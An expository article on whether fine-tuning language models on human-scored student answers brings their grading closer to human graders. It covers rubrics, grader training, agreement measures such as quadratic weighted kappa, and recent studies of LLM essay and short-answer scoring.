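# Training language models to score student work: does it bring them closer to human graders?

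## How student answers are scored, and how agreement is measured

Automated scoring uses computer programs to score what students write in tests and coursework. It deals mostly with constructed responses, which are answers students write themselves, from a sentence to an essay. Unlike multiple-choice answers, which can be checked against a key, constructed responses take judgement to score, because two students can put the same idea in different words and many answers are only partly right. Testing programmes hire and train people to score them, which is slow and expensive.

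General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can score an answer from written instructions alone, but their scores often differ from human scores, and sometimes the reasons differ too. One proposed remedy is to train a model on answers that people have already scored. Judging this remedy requires knowing what human scores are based on and what the usual agreement statistics do and don't measure.

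### How people score an answer

A question about a doghouse can illustrate the scoring process. It is an item (one question or task in an assessment, with its scoring rules) from a science test that OSPI (2012), Washington State's education office, released for teachers to use. Students first see an experiment with a lamp and jars whose lids differ in colour. They then have to use the results to describe the best paint colour for a doghouse that two characters, Brandi and Jerry, are designing.

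The Hewlett Foundation funded the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a contest in automated scoring. *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (Higgins, Brew and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2012 short-answer round, which had ten items, nearly all for tenth-graders. Each item had a rubric, and each answer had two human scores. Much of the later research on short answers uses this collection.

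*Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (Ormerod and Kwako, 2024) explains how one student's answer about the colour of a doghouse was scored. The student chose black and wrote that "it can make the doghouse more warmer on summer days". To earn the full 2 points, a student has to describe how the chosen colour might affect the inside of the doghouse and support the description with results from the experiment. This answer got 1 point because it said that black makes the doghouse warmer but didn't mention the experiment. Wanting a warmer doghouse in summer apparently didn't affect the score. Spelling and grammar don't count on these items either.

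Written this way, the scoring rules form an analytic rubric, in which the grader judges each criterion separately and then combines the results. A holistic rubric describes each score level for the answer as a whole. A holistic version of the doghouse rules might give 2 to an answer that explains the colour's effect with data from the experiment, 1 to an answer that does only part of this, and 0 to any other answer. The two versions produce the same scores on an item this small, but they may differ on an essay, because a holistic rubric requires the grader to weigh organisation, argument and grammar together, and two graders can both arrive at a 4 by weighing them differently. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports from the education literature that holistic rubrics are faster to apply but less informative than analytic ones.

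Analytic rubrics can be long even for short answers. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) uses two biology items, one of which asks students to explain how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke impairs exercise. The rubric has ten yes/no categories, and the score is the number of categories the answer satisfies. Level-by-level rubrics pose a different problem, which *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) examines using 16,572 German answers to science and mathematics questions. A higher level may require X and Y where the level below requires X or Y, so an answer that meets the higher description also meets the lower one. The grader therefore has to pick the best-fitting level rather than mark every description that is true.

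Testing organisations train graders on real student answers because no rubric can settle every case in advance. NCES, the US agency that runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), provides 200 sample answers for each item. Its specialists select some as anchor papers, which show what each score looks like, and others for practice and qualifying sets. Graders then train on one item at a time, usually in teams of ten to twelve, while trainers record scoring decisions and refinements to the scoring guide. Some of the guidance graders apply is therefore in the anchor papers and trainers' notes rather than the original rubric, so a model given only the rubric receives less guidance than the graders did.

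ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the organisation behind the GRE, describes how graders are then tested and monitored. They take a qualifying test before their scores count. During live scoring, supervisors slip in answers whose scores an expert panel has already agreed, and rescore some of each grader's work. Graders who stray too far from the agreed scores get more training or stop grading.

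A second person scores some of the answers. NCES's *Science Interrater Agreement* gives the share for NAEP science as 5 percent in large samples and 25 percent in smaller ones. *The Quest for Consistency*, from the scoring contractor Measurement Inc., notes that scoring every answer twice and resolving every disagreement would maximise accuracy, but state programmes have to balance that against practical limits. When two scores differ by more than a set amount, a programme may collect another. It then averages the scores or replaces them with a senior grader's score. The result becomes the recorded score, which is usually all that a training set contains from this process.

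### How a model produces a score

Research on scoring by computer goes back to 1966, when Ellis Page showed that an essay's length correlates strongly with its human score. Later essay scorers such as ETS's e-rater computed features closer to writing quality, such as grammatical accuracy and range of vocabulary, and used regression to turn them into a score. For short answers, some developers wrote word patterns by hand for each question. Luis Tandalla won the 2012 ASAP short-answer contest with a mixture of handwritten patterns and features based on single words, and the four runners-up came close using little more than the words themselves. Neural networks later replaced handmade features, and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, became the usual starting point. Researchers then turned to generative models, first prompting large commercial ones such as GPT-4 and later fine-tuning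 small open ones such as Llama 3. By 2026 Gurin Schleifer and colleagues were comparing GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a fine-tuned BERT-type model for Hebrew.

Current methods differ first in whether a developer adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A prompted grader is a general-purpose model that follows scoring instructions, sometimes with a few scored examples, without any change to its weights. A trained grader is a model whose weights a developer has adjusted using student answers scored by people.

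The simplest prompted grader needs no scored answers. Ormerod and Kwako's prompt tells the model that it is a grading assistant, gives the score range, the rubric and the student's answer, and ends with the word "Score:". The model generates a single token (a word or a piece of one), and anything other than a whole number counts as a 0. A formatting error can therefore result in a 0, which may lower an untrained model's agreement with human graders for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

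Scored answers in a prompt serve roughly the same purpose as anchor papers. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for scoring stories by sixth-graders. The rubric lists the features that support each score, and the anchor responses show how it applies to that item. The prompt also states that length is not a criterion. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each yes/no category of each item and included up to ten scored answers, half of which met the category. They ran every prompt three times per answer and took the majority verdict. Prompting has no training objective to correct inaccurate scores, so someone has to notice them and rewrite the prompt.

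Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task, and it takes many more scored answers. Ormerod and Kwako used about 1,000 per item (984 for the doghouse item) and trained a new model for each item. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues had answers from 669 students and fitted 20 classifiers, one for each category of each item.

Encoder models such as BERT process a whole text at once and usually output a label. To turn one into a grader, a developer replaces its last layer with a classification head, which outputs a probability for each possible score. For each training answer, the software computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the recorded score, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the black-doghouse answer has a recorded score of 1 and the model assigns that score a probability of 0.2, the loss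 is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36. In a less common variant, regression, the model outputs a single number and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the recorded score.

A head with three outputs works only for items with three score levels. Sun and colleagues avoid this limit by giving the model the answer together with the description of one score level at a time. The model produces a number $z_j$ for how well level $j$ fits the answer, and the formula $P(j) = e^{z_j} / \sum_l e^{z_l}$ turns these numbers into probabilities over the levels. The loss is again $-\log$ of the probability of the recorded level. One model can therefore learn from 10,781 answers to 90 questions with different rubrics, and it can score any new question that has a rubric.

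Decoder models such as GPT and Llama generate text one token at a time. A developer can fine-tune one to output a score without changing its architecture. Each training example is the scoring prompt followed by the recorded score, and the loss is $-\log$ of the probability the model assigns to that score as the next token. Ormerod and Kwako prefer this to a classification head because the model keeps much of its general ability and can still write an explanation afterwards.

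Adjusting every weight of a decoder with 7 billion weights takes at least 28 gigabytes of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less, because the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The trained model replaces a $d \times m$ weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times m$, and $r$ is small. The product $BA$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r = 32$, the value Ormerod and Kwako chose, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million. They also stored the frozen weights at reduced precision. With both methods, their four models took up between 2.4 and 6 gigabytes.

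All of these training objectives reward matching the recorded score. Even when the rubric is part of the input, the loss has no term for its criteria or for the human graders' reasons. A model can therefore lower its loss by reproducing the graders' mistakes, or by using a shortcut, a feature such as length or a keyword that predicts human scores in the training data but is not what the rubric asks for. Cross-entropy also treats all wrong scores alike, so if the recorded score is 0, probability misplaced on 2 raises the loss no more than probability misplaced on 1. Ormerod and Kwako accounted for the size of the gap when choosing which stage of training to keep. They picked the one that did best on a separate set of answers, by a measure that penalizes large gaps.

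### Exact agreement, error, bias and QWK

Score agreement is how closely two graders' scores match, whatever their reasons. The simplest measure of it is exact agreement, the share of answers to which both graders give the same score. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between them. Signed bias is the average gap with its sign kept, so it is positive for a grader more generous than the reference and negative for a harsher one. With $s_i$ for the human score of answer $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ for the machine's score and $n$ for the number of answers, *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives the formulas as

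$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} |\hat{s}_i - s_i|, \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (\hat{s}_i - s_i).$$

The standard measure in the field is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}, \qquad D_{\text{observed}} = \sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{i-j}{k-1}\right)^2 O_{ij}, \qquad D_{\text{expected}} = \sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{i-j}{k-1}\right)^2 E_{ij}.$$

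Here $D$ stands for disagreement, $k$ is the number of score levels, and the squared fraction is the weight of a gap between scores $i$ and $j$. $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers that got an $i$ from the first grader and a $j$ from the second. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It equals the number of $i$'s from the first grader times the number of $j$'s from the second, divided by the number of answers (*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, 2015). A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values are possible.

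In this invented example, a human grader scores 100 answers to one item from 0 to 2, giving 30 of them a 0, 40 a 1 and 30 a 2. Three machine graders score the same answers. The cells show how many answers in each row the machine scored 0, 1 and 2.

| Human score | Grader A: 0 / 1 / 2 | Grader B: 0 / 1 / 2 | Grader C: 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (30 answers) | 25 / 5 / 0 | 23 / 2 / 5 | 20 / 10 / 0 |
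| 1 (40 answers) | 5 / 30 / 5 | 2 / 35 / 3 | 0 / 30 / 10 |
| 2 (30 answers) | 0 / 5 / 25 | 5 / 3 / 22 | 0 / 0 / 30 |

Grader A differs from the human on 20 answers, always by one point. With three levels, a one-point gap has weight 1/4 and a two-point gap has weight 1, so the observed disagreement is 20 × 1/4 = 5. By chance, we would expect 30 × 40 / 100 = 12 answers in each of the four one-point cells and 30 × 30 / 100 = 9 in each of the two two-point cells. The expected disagreement is therefore 48 × 1/4 + 18 × 1 = 30, and QWK is 1 − 5/30 = 0.83.

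Grader B also differs on 20 answers, but by one point on 10 of them and by two points on the other 10. The observed disagreement is 10 × 1/4 + 10 × 1 = 12.5. The expected disagreement is still 30, because B gives as many 0s, 1s and 2s as A does. QWK therefore drops to 0.58.

| | Exact agreement | MAE | Signed bias | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Grader B | 80% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.58 |
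| Grader C | 80% | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.83 |

Grader C gives a fifth of the students one point too many and makes no other errors. It ties with A on every measure except bias, and its expected disagreement also happens to be 30. Readers of a study that reports only QWK can't distinguish a lenient grader like C from an even-handed one.

Real graders can also have similar exact agreement on two items but different QWKs. In Ormerod and Kwako's test data, two people gave the same score to 78.5 percent of the answers to one ASAP reading item and 78.3 percent for another, both scored from 0 to 2, but the QWKs were 0.762 and 0.686. The second item's lower QWK could come from larger gaps between the two people's scores or from a more lopsided spread of scores, since QWK depends on both. In an extreme case, if people give 80 answers out of 100 a 1, 10 a 0 and 10 a 2, a program that always gives a 1 would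 have 80 percent exact agreement with them but a QWK of 0.

Ormerod and Kwako roughly interpret QWK as the probability, above chance, that two raters agree. That interpretation can't explain why graders A and B have different QWKs, since they agree with the human equally often and would also do so by chance. It is safer to think of QWK as the share of the squared disagreement expected by chance that the graders avoid. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) repeats the common labels of "substantial" agreement for 0.6 to 0.8 and "almost perfect" for 0.8 or above. It also warns that QWK shifts with the score distribution and the scale, and that the quadratic penalty may not match what a rubric treats as a serious error. ETS declines to set one threshold for all tests and notes that QWK tends to be lower on short scales such as 0 to 2. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a meta-analysis of 890 QWK results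 on the ASAP short answers, Hardy (2026) concedes that the statistic reduces a complex pattern of errors to one number.

The usual benchmark for a machine grader is human-human agreement, or how closely two people's scores for the same answers match. Higgins and colleagues report values from 0.738 to 0.970 for the ten ASAP items in the training data, with 0.883 for the doghouse item. They found some of these values suspiciously high compared with earlier studies, and wondered whether the second grader had always worked independently of the first. If not, the benchmark for those items is too strict.

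### The same score for different reasons

Two graders can give the same score and still differ in their reading of the item, meaning what they take the question to demand and which parts of an answer they count as meeting it. For example, Ormerod and Kwako fine-tuned four small decoders to score the doghouse answer, and all four gave the correct score of 1, so they count equally in any table of agreement on this answer. They then prompted each model to explain the score. Microsoft's Phi-3 accurately explained that the student described the effect of the colour but left out the results of the experiment. The explanation from Meta's Llama 3 credited the student for choosing black, as if the rubric required that colour. It also called the answer unclear about whether black would make the doghouse warmer or colder, though the student had said warmer, and it never mentioned the missing results.

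An explanation that a model writes on request may not describe how it arrived at the score. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, give this as their main case of an unfaithful explanation. In this example, Llama 3 may have scored on something close to the rubric and explained it badly, and Phi-3 may have done the reverse. Ormerod and Kwako had trained both models on scores without explanations.

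Better evidence comes from answers that would get different scores under different readings of the rubric. For example, a grader might give a point for naming any colour, when the rubric requires the student to state an effect on the doghouse. This grader would score the black-doghouse answer correctly by luck, but would give 1 to "white, because white looks nice", which should get 0. If few students write answers like that, the mistake barely lowers the grader's QWK.

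ETS notes that two sets of scores can correlate highly without measuring the same skill, as reliable reading and mathematics scores often do. It adds that disagreement between a machine and a person differs in kind from disagreement between two people. When a programme assigns answers to human graders at random, one grader's quirks affect students of every sort, but a single model scores everyone, so its quirks can repeatedly affect students who write a particular kind of answer.

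## How general-purpose models differ from human graders

Models prompted to grade can be harsher or more lenient than people. *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*, an August 2026 news story in Times Higher Education, covered a study in which ChatGPT usually gave higher marks than people did. In another 2026 study, of almost 40,000 essays, all five open-weight models tested, which anyone can download and run, were harsher on average than human graders. The gap changes with the model, the prompt, the trait being scored and the quality of the essay, so both findings can be true.

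### Harsher on some essays, more generous on others

The larger comparison, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on three collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one holistic score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, with separate scores from 1 to 5 for six traits in ELLIPSE and three in DREsS. Each model scored the essays once with a short prompt that named the traits and the scale, and once with a prompt that contained the full rubric. Neither prompt included scored essays.

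The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which agreed best with human graders, and for the larger GPT-OSS model. Bias is in points on each test's own scale.

| Model | Essays | QWK, short prompt | QWK, full rubric | Bias, short prompt | Bias, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | ASAP 2.0 | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| Llama 70B | ELLIPSE | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
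| Llama 70B | DREsS | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | ASAP 2.0 | 0.117 | 0.299 | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | ELLIPSE | 0.070 | 0.100 | −1.57 | −1.49 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | DREsS | 0.091 | 0.074 | −1.33 | −1.49 |

Every combination of model, prompt and collection scored lower than human graders on average, by between a twentieth of a point and more than a point and a half. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was harsher than the 70-billion one in all six comparisons. Using the full rubric brought Llama 70B's average score almost level with the human average on ASAP 2.0 but made the model harsher on the other two collections. Kucia and colleagues suspect that several long trait descriptions in one prompt interfere with each other. That's plausible, but the collections also differ in their students and scales, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of traits.

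The averages also don't show the large differences between traits. With the short prompt, Llama 70B scored grammar in ELLIPSE an average of 1.04 points below the human graders, but it scored content in DREsS an average of 0.18 points above them. For grammar, the mean absolute error (MAE) was 1.06, barely more than the bias, so almost all the error came from scoring too low. For content, the MAE was 0.73, about four times the bias, so the model often scored too high and often too low, and these errors mostly cancelled out.

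Kucia and colleagues recommend having people score a small sample of essays, using it to estimate the model's bias, and adjusting the model's scores to offset that bias, with no fine-tuning. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to show that a bias existed, though estimating its size well takes more. Adding a point to every grammar score would remove most of the model's harshness on grammar. Correcting content scores in the same way would do little, because their average is already nearly right. For any trait, the correction would leave the model's ranking of the essays unchanged.

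In the study behind the August news story, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays. The models marked each essay on seven criteria from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined these marks into an overall mark using the university's weights. When the models had only the rubric and the essay, GPT-5.1's mean was 3.6 marks below the human mean of 66.1, and GPT-4o's was about the same. Both models were more lenient than the human markers when the researchers supplied the essays one after another in a single chat, with means 7.3 and 7.1 marks above the human mean.

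GPT-5.1's average moved by almost 11 marks, more than the usual width of a British degree class, although the essays and rubric were the same. Kay and colleagues speculate that the models gave higher marks as the chat went on, but they didn't analyse the order of the marks. The gaps were wider still on single criteria. GPT-4o produced both extremes, marking presentation 8 marks too low and content 16.1 marks too high.

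In the paper's title, "trained" means that the researchers put human marks in ChatGPT's prompt as examples, not that they fine-tuned it. They did this in two of the four set-ups, and in one of those they also included the markers' feedback. In these two set-ups, ChatGPT's mean overall marks were between 2 and about 5 marks above the human mean, and the examples improved agreement on only a few criteria.

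### Marks bunched in the middle

A language model can match the average human mark and still misjudge the best and worst work. In Kay and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 16 marks more than a human to an essay the human marked at 50, and about 13 fewer to one marked at 80.

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project led by the University of Cambridge, found the same pattern with newer models. The project tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on psychology essays from three British universities. On average, every model marked essays several points lower than human markers did when the human mark was 75, and several points higher when it was 50. Model and human marks matched on average somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The models would therefore tend to seem harsh to a department with strong students and generous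 to one with weak students.

Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. Any single mark is partly luck, and essays with the highest marks are more likely to have had a generous marker, so a second marker would tend to give them lower marks. Kay and colleagues had one human mark per essay and chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, which makes the effect stronger. Luck is a poorer explanation for the narrow spread of the models' marks, because a second person as variable as the first would spread marks about as widely. On OpRaise's measure, where 1 means that a model's marks are spread as widely as the human marks, the results ran from 0.47 to 0.82. Kucia and colleagues' best model also used a narrower range than people did on nearly every trait.

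Random variation in the models' output doesn't explain the narrow spread of their marks. When OpRaise had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, Claude and Gemini gave identical marks at least 98 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84 percent of the time. The models also agreed more with each other than with human graders, and averaging their marks can't remove errors they share. Each pair of models had a QWK above 0.74, while the three combined had a QWK with human graders of 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan.

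Better prompting didn't remove the bunching of marks either, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. The researchers varied how much of the rubric the models were given, what they were told about the expected spread of marks, and whether they had to justify a mark before giving it. They then chose the best prompt for each model using 153 of the 761 essays.

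The models put 63 percent of Cambridge essays in the right degree class, but only 53 percent at Nottingham and 35 percent at Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the range of grades, which was narrowest at Cambridge. That could explain the degree classes, because a middling mark is right more often when most essays are middling, but it doesn't explain the QWKs, which a narrow range would normally lower. The type of assessment may also matter, because the Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exams and the Manchester Metropolitan ones were all coursework.

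### Grammar, length and vocabulary

Some score gaps suggest that models and people give weight to different things. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama score school essays from the original ASAP essay contest. Both were harsher than the human graders, ChatGPT more so. The models seemed to take spelling and grammar mistakes into account. People tended to give higher scores to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of such mistakes, even though the rubric covered them. The harsh grammar scores that Kucia and colleagues found two years later fit this explanation. Kucia and colleagues also suggest that, because their prompts didn't mention the students' age or first language, the models may have held learners of English to a native speaker's standard.

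Essay length correlates more strongly with human scores than with model scores in some datasets, and less strongly in others. On ASAP 2.0, its correlation was 0.71 with human scores and 0.47 with Llama 70B's. On ELLIPSE, the correlations were 0.18 for people and 0.33 for the model. OpRaise also found that its models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, while human marks were barely related to any of these features.

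Kucia and colleagues take the ASAP 2.0 result as a sign that the model followed the rubric more closely than people did, but the correlations are too indirect to show this. A longer essay may contain more argument, which the rubric rewards, and noisier scores correlate more weakly with everything, including length. To find out what a model counts as a good answer, researchers need more direct evidence of the rules it applies.

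### The rubrics Mixtral wrote

Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, had Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral with 47 billion parameters, write analytic rubrics for 12 middle-school science items, mostly physics. They compared these with rubrics that people had written for the same items.

In one item, a girl cools one dish of water, heats another and leaves a third at room temperature, then drops a red-coated chocolate into each. Students have to show what the particles of water and dye are doing. The human rubric has four rules. The most demanding requires students to show the particles moving slowly in cold water, faster at room temperature and fastest in hot water. Two more require them to identify the particles and their motion, and the last requires only a meaningful sentence.

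The researchers gave Mixtral the text of each item and the number of score levels, and asked it to write the smallest set of rules that covered the task. They varied the rest of the prompt. One setting included the human analytic rubric for one other item, and another included the rubrics for all 11 other items. Two further settings kept those 11 rubrics and added either the item's own holistic rubric or up to five student answers with their human scores.

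To compare the rules, Wu and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa, an encoder model, that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning from 0 to 1. A rule from Mixtral counted as correct if its similarity to any human rule was at least 0.5. A human rule counted as recovered if one of Mixtral's rules reached 0.6. Precision, $p$, is the share of Mixtral's rules that were correct, and recall, $r$, is the share of human rules that it recovered. The F1 score combines the two:

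$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}.$$

It is 1 when the two sets of rules match completely, and it is high only if both precision and recall are high.

In the second half of the experiment, Mixtral scored 100 student answers per item with each kind of rubric. Accuracy is the share of answers that it put at the same level as the human graders did. The items had two or three levels, with equal numbers of answers at each, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent on two-level items and 33 percent on three-level items.

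| Analytic rubric used for scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 34.83% |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.41% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing one other item's rubric | 0.525 | 0.701 | 0.580 | 49.17% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing 11 other items' rubrics | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 49.41% |
| The same 11, plus the item's holistic rubric | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.752 | 54.58% |
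| The same 11, plus scored student answers | 0.326 | 0.528 | 0.350 | 48.41% |

Each figure is an average over the 12 items, so the F1 column can't be calculated exactly from the two columns before it. The holistic rubric appeared to bring Mixtral's rules closer to the human ones. That rise, from 0.664 to 0.752, wasn't statistically significant, but the fall to 0.350 with scored answers was. Two-thirds of the rules that Mixtral wrote after seeing scored answers matched no human rule.

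Wu and colleagues then read the rules that had failed to match and found that most of those written after a model had seen scored answers named a topic but didn't specify what the student had to state about it. In one item, students explain how heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. Mixtral's rules for this item matched the human ones perfectly when it was given no scored answers, but when it was given them, it wrote rules such as "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating", where "model" means the student's own model of the water. Another rule was the same except that it added "kinetic energy".

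A student could satisfy both rules by writing, wrongly, that the kinetic energy of the water molecules falls when the water gets hotter. Few students are likely to write that. As Wu and colleagues point out, students who mention kinetic energy and molecules have probably also explained the relation correctly, so the keywords do predict the score. That makes them a shortcut that students could exploit once they knew about it.

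### Rubric match and accuracy

Wu and colleagues conclude from the table that a model scores more accurately when its rules are closer to the human ones. They report a rank correlation of 0.94 between F1 and accuracy, based on the table's six rows, with an F1 of 0 for the row without a rubric. The two rankings differ only in the top two places, where the human rubric is first in F1 but second in accuracy. Only six of the 720 possible orderings of six rows would match this well or better, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, and here the sizes suggest a different conclusion.

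Most of the gain in accuracy came from having any analytic rubric. The rubric that matched the human one least, which was full of keyword rules, still raised accuracy from 34.83 to 48.41 percent. Replacing it with the human rubric added only two more points. Adding scored answers to the prompt nearly halved the F1 for the match with the human rubric, from 0.664 to 0.350, but lowered accuracy by only one point, or 12 answers out of 1,200. So there is good evidence that scored answers changed the rules Mixtral wrote, but very little evidence that this change made its scores worse.

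There are at least two explanations for this. Keyword rules may work almost as well as proper ones on ordinary answers, because students who use the right words mostly have the right idea. Or Mixtral may not have followed the rules closely, and any rubric may have helped by giving it a rough idea of what to look for. Accuracy on a random sample of student answers can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing Mixtral on answers that use the right keywords but get the physics wrong could help, since only a grader that followed the keyword rules would give them credit.

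The top accuracy also fits poorly with the conclusion, because Mixtral was about four points more accurate with its own best rubric than with the human one. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model follows rules more readily when they are written in its own style. If so, a rubric's usefulness to a model depends partly on its wording, which matters for the later work on clearer rubrics.

Wording also affects the F1 score. For an item about an inflated ball, the human rule said that air particles inside move faster when the ball gets warmer. After seeing only one example rubric, Mixtral wrote that they move more slowly and take up less space when it's colder. The physics is the same, but the similarity model counted Mixtral's rule as wrong. Wu and colleagues partly defend that decision, because a student who can explain the cold case may not understand the warm one. Still, a low F1 can reflect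 phrasing as well as a different reading of the item. The human rubrics averaged only 2.25 rules, so one such decision can change an item's recall by half.

Mixtral was also given the scored answers only while it wrote its rubrics. When it scored, it had just the rubric and the new answer. The experiment therefore doesn't test the usual practice of including scored answers in the scoring prompt, which other researchers had found to improve accuracy, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The rubrics also may not describe how Mixtral would score if it had never written them. Explanations that a model gives on request have the same problem.

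Mixtral is also a weak test case, because it dates from 2023 and its accuracy of about 50 percent isn't far above guessing on these items. The models in OpRaise's study are more than two years newer, and their scores still differ from those of human markers. But the scores alone can't show whether these models would turn scored answers into keyword rules.

Most importantly, Wu and colleagues did not train Mixtral to score answers. They gave it at most five scored answers per item, in the prompt. Fine-tuning uses hundreds or thousands, from which a model might learn to tell a correct explanation from a list of keywords, or might learn the keywords more thoroughly. Wu and colleagues proposed studying next whether models trained for scoring come closer to a human understanding of the item.

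## Three views of training as the remedy

Researchers disagree about whether training is the right remedy for these differences. Some want to fine-tune models on human-scored answers. Others would keep a general-purpose model and write better scoring criteria for it. Still others think matching human scores is not enough, because a scorer should use criteria that people can inspect and adjust one at a time.

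### Training on scored answers

The first argument for training is that rubrics are incomplete. Latif and Zhai (2023), in *Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring*, use a chemistry question about four gas-filled balloons. Students have to work out from a table which gases could be the same substance. Gases A and D are both flammable and have the same density. One criterion requires students to describe the flammability of A and D as the same, and another requires them to indicate that flammability can be used to identify substances.

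Suppose a student writes "A and D are the same because they both burn". The answer clearly compares the two gases' flammability. The rubric doesn't specify how much to read into "because", so the human graders had to decide whether the answer also indicates that flammability identifies substances. Their scores for answers like this one record those decisions.

Latif and Zhai add that models like GPT-3.5 learned from text such as journals and Wikipedia, while students write quite differently. Hardy argues that teachers can easily decipher younger children's phonetic spellings, but a model's training text may contain nothing like them. Hardy also argues that training a model to predict the next token rewards fluent text, whereas scoring requires a stable decision about what an answer shows. For this reason, Hardy wants researchers to work less on prompts and more on training objectives for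 each item, designed to directly reward agreement with labels that people have checked against the rubric.

The argument about next-token prediction has weakened. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) found that several commercial models could match human graders on a university computer-vision exam without any fine-tuning. The argument about unwritten decisions doesn't depend on the model's ability, because even an expert new to a course would have to learn what its graders accept. These decisions probably matter most for partly correct answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues report that agreement falls on answers of middling quality, and examine how much adapting a model to the task helps.

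A few examples in a prompt can convey some of these decisions, but fine-tuning can use many more. Habibullah and colleagues trained models on about 3,900 graded examples from two exams, most of them long pieces of code. Judging by the length of their prompts, the student work alone would come to about 20 million characters. Even if a prompt could hold that much, the model would have to process it again for every new answer. Fine-tuning processes the examples in advance and stores the result in the weights.

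Habibullah and colleagues also recommend training because it makes model graders less sensitive to wording. When they added the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly" to the prompt, some open-weight models gave almost every student a zero. An instructor could easily write that sentence without expecting this result. Fine-tuning nearly removed the problem, so they advise departments that already have exams graded by two people to fine-tune a model rather than keep working on the prompt.

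### Writing better criteria

Someone who favours better rubrics can instead take the balloon question as a reason to write graders' decisions into the rubric. If graders have decided that "because they both burn" is enough, a teacher can then read that decision in the rubric, dispute it and change it before the next exam. Changing it in a trained model would usually mean rescoring answers and training the model again.

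In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) argues that small models given an explicit rubric can grade open-ended exam answers as reliably as much more expensive models. In Lin's system, a powerful model reads the exam documents once and extracts each question and its rubric, and cheaper models then do all the grading. The official answer was the most useful part of the rubric.

Lin's main evidence is that the scores hardly depended on which model did the grading. That is a form of reliability, but it doesn't show that a teacher would have given the same scores. The scores from OpRaise's models were also closer to each other than to people's scores. Language models also wrote the answers graded in Lin's experiment, so it didn't include the misspellings and half-formed explanations that Latif and Zhai and Hardy worry about. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using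 large language models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which four models grade the same student answers with and without a rubric. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how much the written criteria contribute.

Better criteria also have practical advantages. A department can't train a grader until people have scored enough answers, but it can prompt one as soon as someone has written the rubric. When a better model comes out, the department can reuse the rubric, whereas it would have to repeat the training because the weights that LoRA adds to one model don't fit another. Switching models helps only as much as it improves the grading, though, and among the open-weight models that Habibullah and colleagues tested, larger ones weren't consistently better.

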